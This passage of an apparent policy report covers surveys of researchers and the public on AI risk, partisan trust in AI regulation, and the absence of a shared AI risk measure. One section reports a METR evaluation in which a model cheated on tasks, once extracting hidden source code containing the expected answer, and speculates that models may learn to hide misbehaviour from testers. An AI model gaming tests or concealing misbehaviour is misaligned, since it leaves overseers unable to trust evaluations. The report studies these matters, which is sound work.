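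The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a better test of whether scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because it is much larger than Field's. Grace found that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its literature, but if unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, the two groups should have differed widely. Field's results support the same conclusion, since 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

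A study that followed students through a course on AI safety, and compared them with students on a waiting list, could show whether learning about the subject makes people worry or worry leads them to learn about it. If Field is right that learning comes first, regulators should be able to narrow the dispute by briefing sceptical experts, but if worry mostly comes first, such briefings would change few minds.

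### Disagreement about when

Field asked participants whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. The question combines timing with danger, so someone who agreed might think AGI is harmless or might think it is deadly but a century away. Many public arguments also combine the two.

Suppose one researcher expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, while another expects it in 2080 and puts that chance at 50%. The first would appear more worried in a survey about the next ten years, but the second would appear more worried in a survey with no time limit. For a regulator deciding what to require of firms this year, disagreement about when AGI will arrive could matter more than disagreement about how dangerous it will be.

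Researchers' answers about dates are as sensitive to wording as their answers about danger. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The two outcomes sound almost the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team don't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

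The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids some of this vagueness by asking for specific forecasts and scoring them later, but the experts still disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics, by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. According to Portfolio, the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, and the public expected less than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, describes the institute's surveys as the best available attempt at an answer. It concludes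 that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

Some researchers disagree about when advanced AI will arrive because they disagree about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. In 2016, 29% of AI Impacts respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it was unlikely to be. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were still divided on whether one could happen, when, and how dangerous it would be. Someone who expects an explosion will usually expect advanced AI to arrive early, and will also see a high risk because there would be little time to correct mistakes.

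### Who answered, and what has changed since

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not answer.

| Survey | When | Invited | Responses analysed | Reported response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

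The UCL survey's response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who started it. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which matches the share whose answers the UCL team analysed. The corresponding figures for the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 are 10% and 8%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently. AI Impacts did more to guard against this than O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL. It offered payment, sent an invitation that didn't mention risk, and in 2023 compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Around 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The UCL team paid nobody and accepts that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer.

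Self-selection can strongly skew risk estimates when nobody guards against it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts one, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteer forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%. Half of them also expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

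The large surveys may also include too few researchers from frontier companies. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team think their sample has too few frontier-company researchers, who publish less than they used to. These researchers see the newest models first, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on those models, so it isn't obvious which way under-representing them biases the results.

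Both of the largest recent surveys also date from 2024. Since then, some prominent people have become much more alarmed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warning that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that circulated afterwards. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be compared directly because their time frames and conditions differ. If Williams expects governments to step in, his overall estimate could be much lower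 than Irving's.

Statements like these also come from people who chose to speak. Irving's comes from one of 12 video interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies, published by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says the group is unrepresentative because it approached people it knew, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

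Much of the change in views seems to be about timing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes people who already feared an AI takeover and once expected it in perhaps a decade, but now expect it within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very many people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

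Some new evidence supports the alarm. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the research group METR reported on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying they could help competitors, so outside experts can't check the conclusion. One sceptic complained that too much was missing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

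The wider research community may have moved less. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the resignation and most of the statements. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In December 2024, 51% of the AI Impacts respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. This doesn't show that concern has fallen, because the questions differ and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. But it is a reason not to assume that most researchers now share the alarm of the best-known voices. The researchers also disagreed about timing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it would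 take a fundamental breakthrough. Malicious use, including cyberattacks, was the most common choice for the main danger of the next ten years, at 38%.

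## What the public fears and whom it trusts

The public is more worried about AI than specialists are, but the gap varies by risk, and there may be no gap for criminal misuse. In the United States, most people doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, and most also say it has done too little.

Surveys of public fears and trust are relevant to belief, the third stage of uptake. They show what people think before they hear a warning and how they view some of the institutions that might issue one. But the pollsters did not test how people respond to a warning, and their results don't show whether people who think experts disagree are less trusting.

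### Which fears experts share

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Among the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

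The public and experts differ widely in their concern about some AI risks but not others. Fifty-six percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of experts. The public also worried more about losing human connection (57% to 37%). But 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias, and experts were if anything slightly more concerned than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% to 66%).

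AI experts are unusually likely to keep good jobs as AI spreads, so the gap between them and the public on jobs could come from different prospects as much as from different knowledge. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* fits this explanation. Its technology experts were less pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on employment (43% of experts to 55% of the public), but more pessimistic about its effect on privacy (79% to 66%), elections (67% to 51%) and wealth inequality (70% to 37%).

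The public and specialists can mean different things when they use the same words for AI's risks. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed Americans' written answers about these risks with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. The top fears were that AI would erode human abilities and that people would lose control. Some respondents mentioned the film *The Terminator*, but Yam also connected control with the more ordinary problem that people don't always know when they are dealing with AI. If a regulator warned of "loss of control" in the researchers' sense, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, readers could easily believe the warning but misunderstand what it meant.

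### What Germans and AI academics expect

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared the two groups across far more risks. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years and gave each participant 15 of them at random. About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics, mostly in Germany, rated how likely each scenario was and how risky it would be for them personally. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

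| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 | +77.8 | +68.4 |
| determines warfare | +39.8 | +23.8 | +72.0 | +66.4 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 | +46.4 | +48.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | +43.9 | +57.2 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | +30.7 | +42.3 |

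The experts saw less risk than the public on average (19 against 35 across all the scenarios), but criminal misuse was an exception. Both groups rated it the riskiest of the 71 scenarios. The experts also thought it the most likely, and the public thought only self-driving cars were more likely. It is also the scenario closest to the cyberattack warnings of 2026. A regulator who says that criminals will use AI is therefore telling people something that they and the experts mostly believe already, as the UCL comparison of researchers with the British public also suggested. Americans seem to believe something similar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure.

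The groups disagreed much more about the speculative scenarios. The public leaned towards thinking that AI would escape human control within ten years, while the experts leaned towards thinking it wouldn't. Neither group thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but the experts were much more confident that it wouldn't.

Careless answers may account for part of the gap on extinction. When Brauner and colleagues asked how good or bad each scenario would be, the public gave the destruction of humanity an average of only −43, compared with the experts' −81. Few people are likely to view the end of humanity that mildly, so some respondents probably clicked without much thought. Random clicks pull an average towards zero, which would overstate how likely the public thought extinction was. Random clicks alone can't explain the result on control, where the public's and experts' averages are on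 opposite sides of zero.

The experts' figures are also rough. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 rated any one scenario, and their answers varied so widely that a typical average could be off by some 25 points in either direction. The gaps on control and extinction are larger than that, but the nine-point gap on the riskiness of criminal misuse could easily be due to chance. "Expert" is also a generous label, since 62 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed and 57 as expert or better. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

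People don't seem to fear AI only because they know little about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people with more education, and people who knew more about ChatGPT, saw greater risks. They also cite an argument by Neri and Cozman (2019) that experts can amplify fears such as extinction by speaking about them publicly, even when no disaster has happened. If so, some of the public's worry came from experts, and the public dispute could have spread fear as well as doubt, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect. But a survey taken at one time can't show where people's opinions came from.

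National differences are another reason for caution. Brauner and colleagues also cite a survey of over 10,000 people in eight countries. People in developed countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while those in developing countries were excited about AI's potential.

### A partisan reversal

Pew asked Americans in 2024 and 2026 how confident they were that the US government would regulate AI effectively and that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. The overall results barely changed, but the party whose supporters had been less confident became the more confident one. The table gives the percentage with little or no confidence, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

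| Little or no confidence in… | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| the government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president. The share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government fell by nine points, while the share of Democrats who did rose by 20. One would expect this if people's answers depended mostly on who was running the government.

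Distrust rose by about 20 points in one party and fell by about 9 in the other. If disagreement among experts had been reducing confidence, confidence should have fallen in both parties, because their members are exposed to the same dispute. Expert disagreement could account for some of the average 5.5-point rise in distrust, but so could other causes. For example, The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* suggests that the public had noticed the federal government's failure to produce a coherent set of AI rules.

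Total distrust of companies stayed at 59%, so there is even less for expert disagreement to explain. Republicans' distrust fell by seven points, while Democrats' rose by six. If the experts' dispute were undermining trust in everyone who manages AI, distrust of the companies that build it would probably have risen too.

The timing also points to the change of president. The Next Web mentions another Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. Pew worded that question differently, so the levels aren't comparable with those in the table. But Republicans had already become the more trusting party about two months after Trump took office.

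This argument has a gap, because Republicans and Democrats may hear different experts. If Republicans mostly hear from those who call AI risk exaggerated, and Democrats from those who call it serious, Democrats could lose confidence in the government because they see it ignoring the danger, while Republicans gain confidence because they see it staying calm. The experts' dispute would then be helping to drive the parties apart, and Pew's figures would look the same. To rule this out, a pollster would have to ask people which experts they had heard and what they thought most experts believed.

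Party also explains the reversal much better than it explains the level of distrust. In 2024, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in a government led by their own party, and in 2026, 61% of Republicans did. A 13-point gap between the parties on a question like this accounts for only about 2% of the variation in individual answers. Most people must have some other reason to doubt the government, whichever party is in power. Expert disagreement and a general distrust of Washington might both contribute, but the surveys cannot separate their effects.

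Many AI experts share the public's doubts. In the 2024 survey, 53% of the experts also lacked confidence in the government. Experts differed more with each other than with the public about whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence that companies would do so, compared with 39% of those working for private companies.

### Low trust in AI scientists

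Regulators may struggle to overcome any public distrust of government on AI by citing AI scientists, whom Americans also rate poorly. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used surveys of US adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists worst overall on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society.

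ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, while climate scientists and scientists in general averaged about 3.6. The gap was larger on whether their work causes unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored 2.33 in 2025 and climate scientists 2.99 (lower scores mean more concern). Walter and colleagues conclude that this perception drives the overall difference.

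That finding is some evidence that expert disagreement isn't the main source of the distrust. People rate AI scientists lower mostly because of what their work may do to the world, and they could make that complaint even if every AI scientist agreed. The evidence is indirect, since someone might expect unintended consequences because the experts can't agree on what AI will do.

Opinions of AI did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025 either, although it became more common in daily life, according to *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. The summary comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the University of Pennsylvania centre where some of the researchers work. One year is a short time in which to test whether familiarity improves opinions.

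Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in how people saw AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog. Walter said that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". The reversal in Pew's data is consistent with this, because a weak link between party and opinion can still change direction when the presidency changes hands. Party also explained only about 2% of the variation in Pew's 2026 data.

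The scores don't show how people would respond to a scientist who warns about AI. "AI scientists" include people who build frontier models and people who criticise them. Someone who gives the group a low score because its products seem dangerous might be especially ready to believe a member who warns about them. Experiments that vary the messenger can test this more directly.

### Wanting more from a government one doubts

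The Annenberg Public Policy Center also surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount, and 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little.

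At about the same time, 67% of adults told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew and Annenberg interviewed different samples, so nobody can directly count the people who hold both this opinion and the "too little" opinion. But 65% said "too little", and the two shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of adults must hold both. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for Democrats and 14% for Republicans. Sampling error makes these figures approximate, and the true shares could be much higher.

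People can consistently want more AI regulation and doubt that the government will do it well, just as someone who thinks the local police are useless may well want better policing. A belief that the government has neglected AI is a good reason for both opinions. People may also think that relying on a government they doubt is better than leaving the matter to the companies, in which 59% lack confidence.

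Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. Annenberg found that 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Like the researchers who agreed on the need for more safety research, people can agree that more should be done about AI without first settling how dangerous it is.

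They may still disagree along party lines about who should do it. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The centre stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and that the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. That difference is modest, but 65 points is still a very large gap. Naming two rival candidates encourages partisan answers, though, so the result probably overstates how far the parties disagree about AI itself.

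### Why confidence in regulation isn't belief in warnings

Pew's question is about whether the government can regulate AI effectively, which depends on Congress, the courts, lobbying and money as well as on knowledge. The answers therefore don't show whether people would believe a government agency's warning. An American who expects companies to block every law that would restrain them might have no confidence in regulation, but still install a software update the same day if a federal cyber agency told her that criminals were exploiting the flaw it repairs.

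People distinguish between ability and honesty. Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped* cites an earlier Annenberg survey in which 49% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are competent but only 28% agreed that they are trustworthy. The difference matters for warnings because an authority's competence doesn't determine whether it is telling the truth.

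A warning's effect on belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which can be high even when the authority regulates weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator reluctant to alarm anyone would warn in only 30% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. Its ratio is 6, compared with 4 for the trusted regulator in the earlier example. A firm that initially put the probability of danger at 2% would raise it to about 11% after a warning from the reluctant regulator, compared with 7.5% after one from the trusted regulator. The reluctant regulator's silence would reassure the firm very little, since it stays silent in most dangerous cases too.

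Some of the 65% who think the government has done too little about AI may see it this way, and might take a warning more seriously because it came from a body they consider slow to act. Others may conclude that a government that neglected the problem doesn't understand it, which would lower the ratio. Neither Pew's question nor Annenberg's distinguishes between these two groups.

Another Pew question, which Yam discussed with Wiblin, is a closer guide to whether people would dismiss a warning as hype. Pew asked how people describe AI, and 21% of Americans said others make it a bigger deal than it really is, 36% said a smaller deal, and 36% said about right. This suggests that only a minority would reject a warning just because it sounded dramatic. But the question covers AI's promised benefits as well as its dangers, and those who answered "a smaller deal" might have been thinking of medical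 cures.

These surveys also mostly cover authorities other than the ones that issued the warnings. Pew asked Americans about "the U.S. government", whereas many of the 2026 warnings came from European supervisors, central banks and national cyber agencies, and many were for banks rather than citizens. A bank's security chief may have no faith in politicians but still read every ECB notice closely, because the ECB supervises her bank.

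Pew and Annenberg had finished interviewing by 20 March 2026, before the security incidents of July and before several researchers at leading AI companies publicly gave high odds of human extinction. Their figures therefore can't show whether the incidents made official warnings more believable by giving people an example, or reduced trust in everyone involved.

To connect this to expert disagreement, a pollster would have to ask the same people what share of experts they think agree, known as perceived consensus, and whether they would believe a particular warning from a named authority. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Doubts about expert agreement could make people distrust warnings, but people who distrust authorities could also be quicker to assume that experts are divided. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by changing what a randomly chosen group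 hears about the experts and seeing whether the group's belief in the warning changes.

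## Why there is no shared measure of AI risk

Some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk exists because people measure different things. OpenAI grades its models' cyber capabilities as "High" or "Critical", the ESRB rates systemic cyber risk as "severe", and some researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10%. A reader can't convert any of these measures into another, so she can't tell whether OpenAI, the ESRB and the researchers disagree.

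A shared risk benchmark would be a measure that different parties define, calculate and interpret in the same way. Without one, people may struggle to understand a warning or judge whether to believe it, and a firm that wants to apply the cost-loss rule lacks the probability it needs. The evidence comes from company documents, legal texts and forecasts rather than tests of how audiences respond, so it can't show how many more people would act on warnings if a benchmark existed.

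### What a benchmark needs

Nuclear safety offers a good example. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the limit in the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. A limit like that needs six things:

- a defined harm, here the death of a member of the public
- a unit, here a probability
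- a time period, here one year of a plant's operation
- an agreed way to measure the risk, which engineers have in standard methods for combining the failure rates of equipment and people
- a threshold, here 1 in 10,000
- someone entitled to apply it, here the Office for Nuclear Regulation

Two better-known scales lack some of these and are still useful. The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) rates nuclear accidents and lesser incidents from 1 to 7. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

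| Requirement | INES | CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Radiation exposure, damaged barriers, lost layers of safety | Loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Unit | Levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below | Points |
| Time period | None, since it rates single past events | None in the basic score |
| Way to measure | A published manual | A published formula |
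| Threshold | None that triggers action | Named bands, with "critical" starting at 9.0 |
| Who applies it | The country where the event happened | Anyone, often the software's maker or a public database |

Neither scale gives the probability of harm. INES rates events that have already happened, and even then the rating can take time to settle. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and a month after it began at 7. CVSS combines how easily an attacker could use a flaw with how much damage could result. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity, not risk.

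Critics of both scales complain that a single score leaves out context. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7 on the nuclear scale, although Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material. A software flaw that scores 9.8 on CVSS may hardly matter on an isolated test machine, while one that scores 6 may be urgent if criminals are already using it against payroll systems. CVSS lets organisations adjust a score to their own circumstances. Many use only the basic score, although some firms now consider other information too.

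Even so, if two engineers disagree about how dangerous a software flaw with a score of 9.8 is to their company, they can look up why it got that score and then argue about the company's own circumstances. People who disagree about how dangerous an AI model is often have no such score to start from.

### The companies' own scales

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, and these thresholds are one of the elements the policies share. The companies' thresholds look alike on a quick reading. The table compares three thresholds for help with making weapons, using definitions from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and, for Anthropic, a summary called *CB Threat Models*.

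| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, CB-1 | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Meaningful" | "Significant" | "Uplift" in reference scenarios |
| With what | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
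| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | No baseline in the definition | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the person a model might help by that person's training, while Google DeepMind defines them by their resources. A model that helped only experienced virologists with little money could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A model that helped a novice make a small quantity of a known poison might cross only OpenAI's.

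The thresholds for more dangerous models differ even more. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a known one from start to finish without human help. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now reaches Anthropic's CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that could make a known pathogen on its own would be "Critical" at OpenAI without reaching CB-2 at Anthropic.

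Anthropic's definition used to refer to moderately resourced teams with expert support. On 26 May, the company revised it to track the danger it had in mind more closely (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. That may be fair, but anyone comparing verdicts from before and after that date needs to check that they use the same threshold.

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research have the same problem, even though some are numerical. Anthropic's refers to fitting two years of progress into one. One way to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that for several months. Google DeepMind has a threshold for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company whose rate of progress had doubled, as METR very roughly estimated for Anthropic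 in November 2026, would be about at Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on how people interpreted "substantially". Even Anthropic's number was ambiguous, and in April the company had to explain that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity.

OpenAI even has two scales of its own. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The monetary figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, yet for cyberattacks, the capabilities in the second framework's Tier 3 match those in the first's "Critical" level almost word for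 word, and those in Tier 2 closely match "High". Because nearly the same capabilities are tied to such different amounts of harm, a reader can infer little from the label about how much harm to expect.

She learns even less from it about how likely the harm is. "High" in cybersecurity means, among other things, that a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. To estimate the chance that a particular payroll bureau loses £1 million this year, someone would also have to know how many criminals can obtain the model, how often its safeguards stop them, whom they choose to attack and how quickly their targets repair flaws. Google DeepMind's thresholds come closer to measuring risk because "expected harm" combines the size of a harm with its probability, but the company attaches no probability to them and acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of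 subjective analysis".

The companies also apply their own thresholds, and their verdicts can be less precise than a measurement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. Treating an uncertain case as a dangerous one is sensible, but "cannot rule out" is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance that the model has those capabilities. A bank's security manager who knows "critical" as a CVSS score of 9.0 or more could easily misread the announcement, because CVSS rates flaws in products, while OpenAI uses the word for what an AI model might be able to do.

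### What the EU leaves to developers

EU law does not appear to provide a common scale for AI risk. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary, according to its drafters' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, and offers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

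The Code leaves most of a benchmark's six requirements to the developers. They can express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a grid of likelihood against impact, or as a percentage range paired with a sum in euros. One company could report "moderate" and another "1–2%, €1–5 billion" for the same risk, and both would comply. Developers also define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then decide what risk is acceptable, adding a safety margin that they judge appropriate.

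CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it an important safeguard that companies must decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate, because they then can't relax their standards when a profitable model is ready for release. This does constrain companies, but only to a limited extent, because they can update their frameworks as long as they record what they changed and why. The Code expects such updates as the science improves, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a change improves a framework or relaxes it.

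The requirement to estimate probability may also have less effect than it appears to. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But it expresses those estimates, "where appropriate and practicable", as tiers that describe what a model can do.

The Code does let one public body compare companies. Developers must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most advanced models. If the Office wanted a common scale, it could start by working out where the companies' tiers overlap.

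### One model, three measurements

People who agree on a unit can still disagree on the measurement. METR measures AI models by their "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

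| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the lowest with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and puts the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

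The right scoring rule depends on the question. A company that wants to hand its programming to the model should count cheating as failure, because it would not get the work it asked for. A bank that wants to know whether a model could get around its controls might see the same behaviour as evidence of the skill it fears. Both could cite METR's data accurately and reach very different conclusions.

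METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

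It is hard to judge from the cheating how dangerous a model is. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, because more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. But METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to hide it. A low rate of visible misbehaviour could therefore be a good or a bad sign, and an outsider would need access to the company's internal systems to find out which.

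### Whether better indicators would settle the argument

If people disagree about AI risk because they lack good measurements, they should be able to name measurements that would bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find some in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned group were all experts in the subject, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. An earlier tournament by the institute had found large disagreements between experts and superforecasters.

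The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of these top questions would narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20, averaged across the possible answers. The discussions did not bring the two sides much closer either. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the project in a peer-reviewed journal.

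A surprising answer could shift people's views by more than the average. The group was small, and the institute chose its members because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how other experts would respond. But if some of the best indicators both sides could devise would close only a twentieth of the gap, a shared benchmark for today's models probably won't end the dispute over extinction.

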